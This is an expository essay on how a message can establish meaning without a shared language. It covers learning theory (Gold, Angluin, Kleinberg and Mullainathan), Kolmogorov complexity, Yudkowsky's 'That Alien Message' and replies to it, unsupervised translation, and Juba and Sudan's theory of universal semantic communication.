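The tests provide the best evidence that a message can establish what its symbols refer to, which the earlier arguments made look difficult. Reddick began by decoding brackets and got as far as the Earth's atmosphere without a dictionary. But she and Busch had learned the same physics, and she already knew the composition of the Sun. Some of this knowledge would be available to aliens. A water molecule has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom on any planet, so an alien chemist could use the same shortcut she did. It is less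 clear that aliens would group physical facts into the same quantities, or look for the formulas that human physicists consider fundamental. A test in which both people have a degree in physics can't separate knowledge that aliens would share from knowledge that may be specific to humans.

Testing messages across cultures would help a little. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* proposes that students in countries such as the United States and China exchange messages through a website and see which ones are understood. The paper accepts that testing a message for aliens on humans sounds paradoxical, but no other available species builds radio telescopes. If students in one country couldn't understand a message from the other, that would be a good reason not to send it to another star. Understanding it would be weaker evidence that aliens could too, because students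 in both countries learn the same periodic table.

Each test also had somebody who knew the answer. Heller marked the solutions, and de Paulis could tell the Chaffins that theirs was correct. The physicist who saw an iron atom in Drake's picture found nothing in the message to rule out that reading. A long message with many overlapping statements, like Busch's, protects better against such mistakes, because a wrong guess is likely to make some later statement false. This seems a better reason to prefer constructed languages than the bits they save.

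In some respects the tests were harder than reading a real message would be. Busch's students had an hour, while the recipients of a real message could work on it for centuries and might have better methods than pencil and paper. These advantages could help them understand much of the arithmetic and physics, even if it was presented in a way that was strange to them. It is not known whether they would also help with the dialogues of Ha and Hi, since none of the four messages contained anything like them.

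## What a reader can learn from examples alone

The people who deciphered the test messages got tired, ran out of time and made mistakes, so a better reader might have learned more from the same digits. To study how much more, theorists have imagined readers with perfect memory and unlimited computing power. Even these readers can't always find the rule behind a list of examples, although they can do some useful things without it.

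### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a mathematical model of learning a language from examples. In this model, a language is a set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English or all the true sums in some notation. The learner starts with a class of candidate languages, one of which is correct. A teacher presents strings from the correct language one at a time, in any order and with any repeats, as long as every string eventually appears. The learner guesses a language after each string and is never told whether the guess is right. If the learner reaches the correct guess after finitely many strings and keeps it forever, it has identified the language "in the limit".

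If every candidate language is finite, a learner can identify the right one from examples alone by always guessing the language that contains exactly the strings it has seen so far. Once every string in the language has appeared, that guess is right and stays right. But Gold proved that no learner can identify every language this way in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language.

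*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a proof that also works for many other classes. A small version of the proof uses rows of pulses as the strings. Let *F*ₙ be the language containing the rows of 1 to *n* pulses, and let *N* be the language containing every row.

1. The teacher repeats "•" until the learner guesses *F*₁. The learner has to do this sooner or later, or it would fail when the right language really was *F*₁.
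2. The teacher then adds "••" and repeats the two rows until the learner guesses *F*₂.
3. The teacher goes on like this with *F*₃, *F*₄ and so on.

If the learner ever fails to make the next guess, the teacher repeats the same rows forever, and the learner fails on a finite language. If the learner always makes the next guess, the teacher eventually presents every row of pulses. The right language is then *N*, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on it.

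The difficulty disappears if the teacher also presents strings that don't belong to the language and labels them as wrong. The learner can list the candidates in some order and always guess the first one that fits every example so far. Any wrong candidate ahead of the right one differs from it on some string, and the label on that string eventually rules the candidate out. With positive examples alone, this strategy can get stuck on a candidate that contains all of the right language plus some extra strings, because no example will ever conflict with it.

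A learner can identify a much larger class of languages from labelled examples than from positive examples alone. No learner can identify all the regular languages from positive examples in an arbitrary order. Regular languages are the ones a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. With labelled examples, a computer can identify all the primitive recursive languages, many of which have far more complicated grammars. These are roughly the languages whose strings a program can check using only loops whose length is set before they start.

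Gold also found an exception when the teacher must order the strings by a primitive recursive rule. A learner can then use positive examples alone to identify any language that a computer can list. The learner looks for a program that generates the whole sequence, rejecting any that predicts a wrong next string. So a regular order can partly replace negative examples. But the reader has to assume the order is regular, and a sender can't explain this assumption in a language the reader hasn't learned yet.

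Johnson argues that Gold's theorem doesn't show that children are born knowing a good deal about grammar, as psychologists once thought it did. Gold's learner must succeed with every possible order of examples and has unlimited time, whereas children only need to learn from normal surroundings and do so within a few years. The same objection partly applies to interstellar messages, because a sender who wants to be understood won't deliberately choose an order that defeats the reader, as the teacher in Gold's proof does. But the sender also doesn't know which order would suit the reader.

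### Why Lincos needs more than a list

The first lessons of Lincos give the reader only positive examples, in the form of true statements. In Gold's terms, a reader who takes "=" to mean "is no greater than" has guessed too large a language, and no statement like "•• = ••" can correct the mistake. Guessing the smallest language that fits would avoid this mistake, but if the largest number so far is 50, "equals, for numbers up to 50" also fits, and it is smaller than equality without a limit. If the reader considers a version of equality for each possible limit, as well as equality without a limit, the candidates have the same pattern as the rows of pulses, and Gold's theorem applies.

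In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when positive examples are enough. Every candidate language must have a finite set of telltale examples that no smaller candidate within it fully contains. Unlimited equality has no such set if the reader counts every limited version as a candidate. If the reader ignores the limited versions, as a human would, a single example can be enough. The same list of sums can therefore work for one reader and fail for another, depending on which candidates each considers.

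Busch's statements with "≠" work as negative examples for "equals". The wrong solutions that Ha answers with "Mal" in Freudenthal's dialogues work similarly. But in both cases, the reader must first learn which word marks the negative examples.

In an appendix to the draft that introduced the interpreter's swapped words, Juba and Sudan find that Lincos depends on the assumptions that the sender gives enough examples to make a concept "obvious" and that the reader connects this concept with the new symbol. They can't say how many examples would be enough in general, and they share Blum's complaint that Freudenthal never defined his problem precisely.

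They also point out that Freudenthal has to assume that lists of examples can capture every concept he wants to teach. This is plausible for "equals", since someone who knows exactly which equations are true knows most of what the sign means. It is much less plausible for "promise" or "polite", because a reader could learn which sentences Freudenthal's speakers Ha and Hi would say and still have no idea what a promise is. In Gold's model, even a successful learner learns only which strings belong to the language, which is knowledge of its structure and not of what the strings refer to.

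### Producing sentences in an unidentified language

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's setting but changed the learner's task. After each example, the learner has to produce a string that the teacher hasn't yet presented, instead of naming the language. From some point on, all of these strings must belong to the right language. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for any list of infinite languages, even an endless list, as long as it can check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list.

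One of their examples shows how this is possible. Suppose the right language is an evenly spaced sequence of whole numbers that goes on forever, either in both directions or only upwards from some starting point. A learner who has seen 7 and 12 can safely say 17, 22 and 27, because every sequence that contains 7 and 12 also contains these. But no learner can always identify the sequence, because it may never learn whether the sequence has a first number.

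The examples so far may not guarantee that any new string is correct, so the algorithm has to risk being wrong. After *t* examples, it goes through the first *t* languages on the list in order and ignores those that conflict with the examples. It marks each remaining language that is contained in all the remaining ones before it, then produces a new string from the last language it marked.

This works in the end because only finitely many languages come before the right one on the list, and each of those that doesn't contain the whole right language will eventually conflict with an example. Once all of these have done so, the right language always has a mark, and any marked language further down the list lies inside it. The learner may still be using the wrong language, but all of that language's strings are correct.

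The learner gives up range to do this. It may end up using smaller and smaller parts of the language, like a tourist who says only "good morning" and "thank you". Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who had large language models in mind, asked whether every method has to give up either correctness or range. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) proved that for some lists of possible languages, no method can have both.

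Kleinberg and Mullainathan also proved that for any finite list of candidate languages, some fixed number of examples is enough for a reader to go on producing correct strings forever. For a message that ends, this result may be more important. Suppose the only candidates are the language of all strings and the language of all strings with an even number of symbols. After a million strings of even length, the next could still be odd, so no fixed number of examples is always enough to identify the language. But a reader who produces only strings of even length is correct from the start in either case.

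A reader of Lincos might therefore learn to write true sums of their own without ever being sure of the rules. This would help them send a reply, but it wouldn't enable them to recognise mistakes. The reader in the last example can't tell whether a string of odd length is wrong, and none of these readers needs to know what any string means.

### Simplicity depends on the reader

Gold's learner treats all candidates equally, but human readers prefer simple explanations. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a way to measure simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints *x* and stops. A million 1s in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because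 few sequences of tosses have a description much shorter than the full list.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or in more technical terms on the reference machine that runs it. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two universal machines *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that for every string *x*,

|*K*ᵤ(*x*) − *K*ᵥ(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program that makes *U* behave like *V*. Any program for *V* can run on *U* with the interpreter in front of it, which adds only the interpreter's length. The same works in the other direction. The constant *c* is the length of the longer interpreter, so it doesn't depend on *x*.

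This makes simplicity nearly objective for very long strings, but it may guarantee nothing for short ones. Suppose two readers have reference machines for which *c* is 1,000 bits, and they receive a 200-bit message. They consider two explanations, A and B, each a program that prints the message.

| | Length of A | Length of B | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 120 bits | 160 bits | A |
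| Second reader | 170 bits | 110 bits | B |

The length of each explanation differs by only 50 bits between the readers, well within what the theorem allows. The theorem could hardly rule out any table here, because a disagreement of 1,000 bits would never come up. Either reader can explain the message by listing its 200 digits, which takes a program only slightly longer than 200 bits. The readers' preferences can also be strong. If each reader halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, the first considers A about a trillion times as likely as B, and the second considers B about a million trillion times as likely as A.

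A longer message can lead both readers to the same explanation. Suppose the sender used A, which predicts all the later digits, while B gets some of them wrong. Keeping B then requires corrections, which might take 10 bits for every 100 new digits. The second reader will find A simpler after a little over 600 new digits. Changing machines can alter the gap between two explanations by at most 2*c*, or 2,000 bits. So once B is more than 2,000 bits longer than A for the first reader, it is also longer for every reader whose machine is within 1,000 bits of the first reader's. This takes a little under 20,000 new digits. With these invented numbers, Busch's 75 kilobits would be more than enough, but the 1,679 digits of the Arecibo message would be too few.

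Making the message longer helps only if the added text contains something new. Repeating the message protects it against noise, but a reader who has already corrected B can copy the corrections along with the rest. No amount of text helps if the two explanations predict exactly the same digits, as they do when one reader has swapped left and right throughout. Nobody knows how large the constant would be for a human and an alien, or whether an alien's sense of simplicity resembles any programming language.

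### Finding the width of a picture

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly for every string, so researchers have to estimate it. Zenil and colleagues did this for the Arecibo message, and in a 2025 revision of their paper they describe tests on many other pictures. Their method cuts each possible layout into blocks of four by four dots, looks up each block's complexity in a table compiled from the output of small Turing machines, and adds the results. The blocks tend to be simplest at the right width, where dots that belong together line up.

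The team compared this estimate with two more familiar measures: how far a standard compression program could shrink the data and how statistically unpredictable the digits were. For six very different pictures, the correct width was always among the three best candidates, and the team's own estimate ranked it first for four. They then tried 102 photographs from a standard collection, and the estimate was lowest at the correct dimensions for about 80% of them. Some of the mistakes were nearly right. For one picture 500 dots square, the first candidate gave a mirror-like image and the second was correct.

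Noise was a greater problem. The estimate still dipped at the correct width of the Arecibo picture when about 1.5% of the digits were wrong, but the dip disappeared as the errors increased. The method worked with far more noise when each dot of the original picture became a square of six by six dots. A sender could enlarge the picture this way in advance, but the message would be 36 times as long.

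Zenil and colleagues describe their method as independent of any choice of computer or programming language. In theory, that holds for long messages, by the invariance theorem, but a block of sixteen dots is very short, so its place in the table could depend a good deal on which small machines the team ran. The two other measures often gave the same widths, so the choice of machines probably doesn't matter much for ordinary pictures.

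They also see a strong connection between geometry and semantics in their results. But the method recovers how many dots go in each row, and a diagram of a machine and a map of a city could have the same width and about the same complexity.

### How much a faster thinker could infer

A reader who understands pictures could in principle infer far more than their width. In Yudkowsky's (2008) story *That Alien Message*, stars across the galaxy start to brighten or dim, one every second, and the changes spell out a binary message of 4,194,304 digits. The humans in the story, who are on average much more intelligent than we are, soon notice that the digits come in groups of 32 and that the message roughly repeats itself every 512 groups, as the rows of a picture would. After years of work, they are left with two theories. The grid either shows objects in a five-dimensional space or is the starting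 position of a cellular automaton, like the Chaffins' dots.

Ten years later a second grid arrives. It is what the humans would expect if the five-dimensional objects had moved slightly, and it doesn't fit any of the main automaton theories. Over several more grids, the humans work out much of the physics of the world in the pictures. Long afterwards, they realise that the senders are slowly trying to teach them the word for "rock".

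Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that humans come nowhere near using all the information in what they see. He compared them with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data, gives more weight to shorter ones, and discards those that conflict with what has happened so far. By this standard, he argued, a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepted that a single binary digit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that it gives no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

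titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 that a few frames could not single out even Newton's theory of gravity. A careful reasoner might well discover that the apple is a solid object and that it accelerates steadily. But Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, and two apples on a webcam fall side by side without visibly moving together. The attraction between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a light breeze pushes billions of times harder. Someone who has never heard of the Earth would do better to suppose that things simply accelerate downwards. titotal illustrated the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics whose software contained neither theory of gravity.

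This reply is convincing about what the reasoner could know, but Yudkowsky had claimed only that it would consider the hypothesis. The second grid in his story illustrates the difference, because the humans had already thought of the right theory but needed new data to reject its main rival.

An online debate about the story raised another objection. A reader given a megabyte of telemetry, the readings that a machine sends back from its sensors, could tell that the file has structure because it compresses well. The reader may notice that every twentieth byte starts a group of four that changes slowly. Those four bytes could be one whole number, one number with a fractional part, or two readings from a pair of sensors. Even a reader who guessed correctly that they were a pressure wouldn't know whether the unit was kilopascals or pounds per square inch. The number might also be a raw voltage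 count that can't be interpreted without the manufacturer's calibration table.

As the telemetry shows, a reader can compress data very well without knowing what it is about, but richer data can narrow down the possibilities. Suppose the file also recorded the temperature of the gas in the same sealed tank, in degrees Celsius. The pressure would be nearly proportional to the temperature once the reader added about 273 to each temperature. A physicist might recognise the gas law from this and work out what both columns measure, though the units of pressure would still be uncertain. Engineers who face an unknown file format usually avoid such guesswork by changing one setting in the software and seeing which bytes change, but the reader of a one-way message can't do this.

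In 2022, one participant in the debate tested this by posting a file of 2,095 numbers, presented as a possible alien message, and giving the others two weeks to find the program that produced it. They needed two days. This is good evidence that a group of people can find a simple rule in strange data, but the numbers were in a standard format that most computers use, and the file contained every number the program had produced. A harder sequel, *Challenge*, used a program of about the same length that took nearly ten minutes to run. It was meant to show how hard it is for humans to work out even fairly simple programs from their output, and its creator would have been "shocked" if anyone had solved it.

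A short explanation can be almost impossible to find. For example, a very short program can reproduce a megabyte of zeros encrypted with a good cipher and a long random password. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner would find that program because it tries all of them, but any real reader, however intelligent, would see what looked like random digits. What a reader can learn therefore depends on computing power as well as data, and a sender who wants to be understood should leave obvious regularities at every stage of the message.

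### Translating without a bilingual text

Instead of writing a lesson, a sender could transmit an enormous amount of ordinary text and leave the reader to find the patterns. This has worked between human languages. In 2017 two research teams trained systems to translate between English and French without showing them any sentence alongside its translation. Words such as "king" and "roi" appear in similar contexts in both languages, so a computer can make a kind of map of each vocabulary and then look for the best way to align the two. But Anders Søgaard and colleagues found in 2018 that a leading method of matching vocabularies did much worse when the languages were less similar or the texts covered different subjects. French and English speakers also live on the same planet, have the same kind of body and share much of their history, whereas a sender and reader might have none of these in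 common.

In 2023 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a theory of when such translation should be possible, with whale calls in mind. The reader has many texts in the unknown language, a set of candidate translators, and a good sense of which texts are plausible in their own language. They pick the candidate whose translations are the most plausible overall. A translator that confused "eat" with "sleep" would soon produce implausible sentences, such as "The whale slept two squid."

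As a simplified example, suppose there are a trillion wrong translators, and each has a one in ten chance of turning any given text into obvious nonsense, independently of the other texts. The chance that a given wrong translator gets through 400 texts undetected is 0.9⁴⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10¹⁹, so the chance that any of the trillion does is less than one in a million. Goldwasser and colleagues proved more careful results for two simplified models of language and checked them on artificial data. They found that translation gets more accurate as the language becomes more complex and as the two sides have more in common. Complexity helps because it gives a wrong translator more chances to produce nonsense.

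The theory needs the right translator to be among the candidates, and it gives no fast way to find that translator. The correct translations must also seem reasonably plausible to the reader. This could be a serious problem with aliens, because an accurate account of their daily life might sound like nonsense to us, and we would reject it for a wrong translation that sounded more human. Very large collections of text in ordinary human languages can't test the theory cleanly, because they include dictionaries and bilingual documents.

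In 2025 three members of the same group, Orr Paradise, David Gruber and Adam Kalai, proposed a way to check a translation without asking a speaker. Each turn of a conversation is translated separately, and the test is whether the translated turns make more sense in their original order than in a shuffled one. A translator that invents fluent sentences unconnected with the original should fail, because its sentences would make no more sense in one order than in another. However, a translator that consistently swapped "left" and "right" would still pass. Early experiments with constructed languages and with human languages that have little written text were encouraging.

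## Reaching a goal with a partner whose language is unknown

The reader of a one-way message can only settle on the interpretation that seems most likely, but someone whose partner replies can act on one interpretation, see what happens and then try another. In a 2007 draft that led to a conference paper the next year, the computer scientists Juba and Sudan studied how much two parties could achieve this way without any common language. They found that this depends mostly on whether the party with the goal can check that it has been reached.

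### Bob's problem

Bob wants the answer to a hard yes-or-no question, such as whether his computer has a virus. He has an ordinary computer that can also toss coins, and he must finish in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice has unlimited computing power, but Bob doesn't know her language. They take turns sending each other strings of 0s and 1s.

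Some Alices are useless to everyone, such as one who never replies. To exclude them, Juba and Sudan needed a definition of "helpful" that didn't require Alice to speak Bob's language. It isn't enough for Alice to always give the right answer in some code. Suppose she secretly tosses a coin before each reply, and gives the right answer after heads and the opposite after tails. Someone who knew how each toss landed could decode her answers, but Bob can't learn anything from them.

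In their definition, Alice is helpful for a problem if some efficient user, Bea, can solve it by talking to her. Bea must get the right answer with a probability of at least two thirds, and the same Bea must succeed whatever anyone has said to Alice before. Bea may speak Alice's language perfectly, but Bob knows only that someone like Bea could exist.

Bob is universal for a problem if he can solve it in polynomial time with every helpful Alice. Juba and Sudan also require that his chance of ending up with a wrong answer be at most one in three with any Alice, helpful or not. He can make this chance much smaller by repeating his checks.

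### How a weak computer can check a strong one

If Bob mistakes Alice's "yes" for "no", he gets a wrong answer that looks as plausible as the right one, so he needs a way to check answers he couldn't have worked out himself.

Computer scientists had already found one, called an interactive proof. For example, someone who can't tell red from green holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says the colours differ. The holder puts the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576, so twenty correct answers would make the holder almost certain that the colours differ.

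Around 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that an efficient checker can verify answers this way for exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. One is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A computer can try every line of play, reusing the same memory for each, but there may be far too many to finish. Hex is also PSPACE-complete, which means an efficient program can translate any problem in PSPACE into a question about Hex.

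### Trying every interpretation

Juba and Sudan proved that there is a universal Bob for every PSPACE-complete problem. He works through a list of guesses.

1. Bob picks an interpreter, which is a program for putting questions to Alice and reading her replies. He also picks a time limit and a possible answer, yes or no.
2. He runs an interactive proof of that answer, using the interpreter to ask Alice for the prover's side of the conversation.
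3. If the proof convinces him, he accepts the answer. Otherwise he tries the next combination.

Alice can play the prover in step 2 even though a helpful Alice only has to answer questions about Bob's original problem. Working out the prover's best next reply is itself a problem in PSPACE. If the original problem is about Hex, Bob can translate "What should the prover say now?" into questions about Hex positions and ask Alice those.

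Bea's way of talking to Alice is one of the programs on the list, so Bob eventually reaches it. The wrong interpreters he tries first may produce nonsense, but it is very unlikely to pass the test, and Bob repeats each proof enough times to make the chance of accepting it negligible. He also returns to earlier interpreters with longer time limits, so a program that never finishes can't stop him from trying the others.

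Interactive proofs were designed to protect a checker from a prover who might lie. Bob uses them to protect himself from his own misunderstandings. If a wrong interpreter garbles Alice's words, the proof fails, just as it would if she lied.

### Questions whose answers Bob cannot check

Juba and Sudan proved that the method doesn't extend beyond PSPACE. Their proof uses classes of Alices that are semantically closed. If such a class contains one Alice, it also contains every Alice who behaves the same way through a dictionary, provided that an efficient program can translate in both directions. These other Alices may respond in any way to messages that the dictionary doesn't cover. If a problem is outside PSPACE and the class contains only helpful Alices, every Bob fails with at least one Alice in the class. No single Alice fails with every user, because each has a Bea who succeeds with her.

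The proof assumes that no Alice can mislead Bob. He must therefore reach the right answer even with an Alice who always says whatever is most likely to end the conversation quickly. A computer with a polynomial amount of memory can work out what this Alice would say and what Bob would conclude, so it can solve the problem without either of them. The problem must then be in PSPACE.

So for a problem outside PSPACE, some Alice misleads Bob about some question. She may not be helpful, but it is easy to construct a helpful Alice who misleads him in the same way. Suppose Bob's longest message in that conversation has 50 digits. The new Alice treats every message of up to 50 digits as the misleading one did, and gives proper answers to messages that begin with 51 zeros. Bea can get help by adding the zeros, but Bob never does in this conversation. Sudan warned in *Universal Semantic Communication*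 (2009), slides for a talk, that this makes Bob wrong about only finitely many questions.

The limit applies to Bob's original question. No program can decide for every piece of software whether it will ever do something harmful, so detecting viruses in general is outside PSPACE. Even if Alice could solve this problem, Bob would have no strategy guaranteed to get the answer from every helpful Alice.

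### The cost of a password

Bob's search can also take an extremely long time. Suppose Alice replies with an empty string to every message that doesn't begin with a certain password. She is still helpful, because Bea's program can include the password. If the password has 20 binary digits, Bob may need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 trials to find it, and each extra digit doubles that number. At a thousand trials a second, the longest possible search grows like this.

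| Digits in the password | Possible passwords | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 million years |

Bob can't shorten the search with a cleverer strategy, because every wrong password gets the same empty reply, which rules out only that password. Someone who knew both parties could have told him the 20 digits.

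Juba and Sudan used passwords to prove that the time a universal Bob needs must grow exponentially with the length of the shortest program for interpreting Alice. If Bob always finished sooner, he would sometimes have to answer correctly before he had found the password. He could then solve a PSPACE-complete problem efficiently without help, by pretending to talk to an Alice who sent only empty replies. This would make PSPACE equal to BPP, the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently using coin tosses. The proof assumes that the two classes differ, as complexity theorists generally expect.

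This is consistent with the claim that Bob finishes in polynomial time, because the number of possible passwords is fixed for any particular Alice, and "polynomial" describes only how the time grows as Bob asks longer questions. But a method with a fixed delay of 37 million years would be useless to Bob, so the first result shows only what is possible in principle.

Juba and Sudan also considered an Alice who has no more computing power than Bob but has some "wisdom" that lets her solve a fraction of the problems he sends. They assumed that Bob can quickly check her solutions, as someone can check a finished timetable for clashes. Bob then looks for a pair of translators, one for his questions and one for her replies, that gives him correct solutions reasonably often. This search can be slow too. If Alice encrypts all her replies, the right translator has to contain the key, so if Bob could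 always find that translator quickly, he could break the encryption.

### A printer with an unknown format

Sudan's slides list the main criticisms of this work, including the question "Who wants to talk to a PSPACE-complete server?" Most people communicate to get something done, such as printing a document or buying a book, so Goldreich and colleagues extended the theory to goals of any kind.

In their version, a user wants to achieve something with the help of a server, such as a printer. The third party is the world, which gives the user documents to print and receives the printed pages. A rule called the referee decides whether the user has reached the goal, based on what happens in the world. Success has to be judged separately from the messages between user and server, which have no fixed meaning because the user may change strategy and different printers use different formats. The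 documents keep coming forever, and the user succeeds if only finitely many are misprinted.

If two printers read 0 and 1 in opposite ways, as the two doors did, no strategy works with both unless the user gets some report of the result.

Goldreich and colleagues use the term "sensing" for the user's ability to tell how things are going. In each round, a sensing rule gives the user a positive or negative signal based only on what the user can observe. A useful rule has two properties.

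- Safety. If the user is failing at the goal, negative signals keep coming.
- Viability. If the user has a suitable strategy for this server, the negative signals eventually stop.

Neither property is much use without the other, since a warning light that is always red is safe and one that is always green is viable. A camera above the printer's output tray could be both safe and viable if the user can compare the pages with the documents. A black-and-white camera would be safe for printing text but not for printing in colour, because it could not show wrong colours.

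### When sensing is enough

The main theorem guarantees a universal strategy, one that reaches the goal with every printer in a class, if two conditions hold. First, a program can list the user's possible strategies one after another, each with its sensing rule. Second, for every printer in the class, the list contains a strategy whose rule is viable with that printer and safe with every other printer in the class.

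The universal user starts with the first strategy on the list. It ignores negative signals for a grace period, since the printer may still be recovering from earlier messages, and then moves to the next strategy at the first negative signal. Safety ensures that the user doesn't stay with a failing strategy forever, and viability ensures that it stays with a suitable one. If the signals are sometimes wrong, the user may abandon a good strategy, so it goes through the list in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keeps returning to every strategy.

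The user never has to be certain that it has found the right format. If a format that works for text fails on the first photograph, the user can switch then. Goldreich and colleagues see this as a reason to act on a guess, because a user who waited for certainty might never print anything.

They also suggest ways to limit the damage from wrong guesses. The user can try the most likely formats first. If the user can reset the printer, a bad message can't affect later ones. Small test pages can expose a bad format before it ruins a large document. But no such method can remove the problem of passwords. If a printer needs a 20-digit password and the user learns whether each page succeeded, their proof implies that for some password the user will send at least 262,144 failed pages on average. This version of the bound doesn't depend on whether BPP and PSPACE differ, because the user needs the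 printer to print, however much computing power they have.

### When sensing is necessary

Some goals have to be reached in a single session. Someone who needs a contract printed before a meeting, for example, has to stop at some point and take the page. Goldreich and colleagues call these one-shot goals and show that sensing is necessary as well as sufficient for a universal strategy to reach them. If a universal user reliably succeeds by the time it stops, its decision to stop is a reliable signal of success, so any universal strategy for a one-shot goal already provides a sensing rule.

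If the strategy works with all helpful servers, this signal is also reliable with servers that help nobody. If an unhelpful server could make the user stop too early, a helpful server could behave the same way towards that user and help only users who send longer messages. The strategy would then fail with a helpful server, as it would with the Alice who answered only messages with 51 zeros in front.

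Goals that go on forever don't always need sensing. Suppose each session succeeds if the right page comes out at some point, even among wrong ones. A user who gets no feedback can print the first document in format 1, the second in formats 1 and 2, the third in formats 1 to 3, and so on. If the printer uses format 7, then from the seventh document onwards the right page will be among those printed. Designers of interstellar messages do something similar when they send the same content in several forms. This method works only if the wrong attempts do no harm, so it wouldn't help with the two doors.

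### Expectations that shorten the search

Real devices often connect within seconds, so they evidently don't search through all possible programs. Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, attribute this to what designers expect of users. For example, files in the PostScript format usually begin with "%!PS-Adobe". To someone who knew nothing about printers, those ten characters would be an 80-bit password. But the printer's designers expected users to know them and didn't intend to keep anyone out.

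Juba and Sudan measure how well two sets of expectations match by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each way of communicating and adding these up. Suppose a printer's designer expects 50% of users to use format A, 30% to use B and 20% to use C, while a user gives the three formats probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. The agreement is 10% + 30% + 20% = 60%. If the user tries formats at random according to their own probabilities, the time they need is at most polynomial in *T*/*α*, where *T* is the time the printer takes with the users its designer expects and *α* is the agreement. A user unsure which of two theories of the printer is right can give each a probability of one half, and the search will take only a constant factor longer than it would with the better theory alone.

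Expectations like these seem unavoidable. Juba and Vempala proved in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning* that if a user can't tell the servers in a class apart before communicating successfully with them, it can work quickly with all of them only if one set of expectations suits them all. Minsky's argument about shared ideas therefore has a more modest use. Even if two minds share nothing that would guarantee understanding, a common preference for counting or for simple rules could move the right interpretation from the trillionth place on the list to the hundredth.

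### Mistakes that teach more than one thing

A user can also search faster when each mistake rules out many possibilities. Suppose a printer has two paper trays, and the user has to send 1 for images wider than some limit and 0 for the others. The user doesn't know the limit, which could be any of 1,048,576 widths, but finds out after each image whether it chose the right tray. The user keeps a list of the limits that fit the results so far, and sends the answer that is correct under most of them. Every mistake eliminates at least half the list, so the user makes at most 20 mistakes. A password of 20 binary digits has as many possibilities, but each wrong guess eliminates only one.

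Learning theorists had studied this kind of problem since the 1970s under the name of mistake-bounded learning. A learner receives examples one at a time, makes a prediction about each and hears whether it was right. The aim is to limit the total number of mistakes, whatever examples come up. Juba and Vempala proved that finding a universal strategy is the same problem when the goal consists of separate one-round sessions and the sensing is immediate and reliable. The incoming message is then the example, the user's reply is the prediction, and the sensing signal indicates whether the reply worked. Any good learning method gives a universal user that makes at most one more error than the learner, and any such universal user is also a good learning method.

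They used the equivalence to show that users can learn a family of strategies efficiently. In these strategies, the user receives *n* numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and sends 1 if the total reaches some threshold. The number of mistakes grows only polynomially with *n* and with the number of digits in each weight. The printer with two trays is the simplest case, where *n* is 1. This confirmed a conjecture by Goldreich and colleagues that sufficiently simple classes of strategies would not require an exponential search.

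The equivalence also shows how quickly the number of mistakes can rise as replies get longer. Suppose the user receives 20 binary digits and has to return 20 others. Each digit of the correct reply indicates whether a different selection of the incoming digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. If the user is told only whether the whole reply is right or wrong, it can make more than 524,000 mistakes in the worst case. If it is also told the position of one wrong digit each time, it makes at most 20² = 400 mistakes. Learning that the third digit was wrong, for example, gives the user one equation about the selection behind it, and 20 independent equations are enough to work out that selection.

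So a printer that reports "unsupported page size" can be much easier to learn to use than one that prints a blank page, if the user can understand the report.

In his doctoral thesis, *Universal semantic communication*, Juba used the theory to design a variant of TCP, a basic internet protocol, that lets computers adapt automatically to small changes in packet format. He concluded that without any common background, searching was too demanding to be practical. The survey *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022) says this line of work laid the foundation for modern goal-oriented communication, but can guide the design only of simple systems, such as a server communicating with a printer.

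### What the theory takes for granted

The original model assumes that Alice and Bob take turns and that each knows when the other has finished. Juba and Sudan admitted that this is questionable for "intergalactic communication" but were optimistic that later work could do without it. Freudenthal similarly assumes that readers of Lincos will interpret a pause as a separator. Turn-taking may be the easiest assumption to relax, because Bob could perhaps also try different guesses about when a message ends.

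The assumption that Alice stays helpful after any history is more restrictive. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs protects the card's owner, but it isn't helpful in Juba and Sudan's sense, because nobody can get money from it after the third mistake. The same applies to a person who takes offence at a mistranslated greeting and never speaks to the visitor again. Goldreich and colleagues similarly require that a suitable user be able to succeed from any state of the world that earlier mistakes might have led to. This excludes a printer that is permanently damaged when it receives the wrong format. The theorems apply to partners with whom mistakes may waste time or paper, or try the partner's patience, but never make later success impossible.

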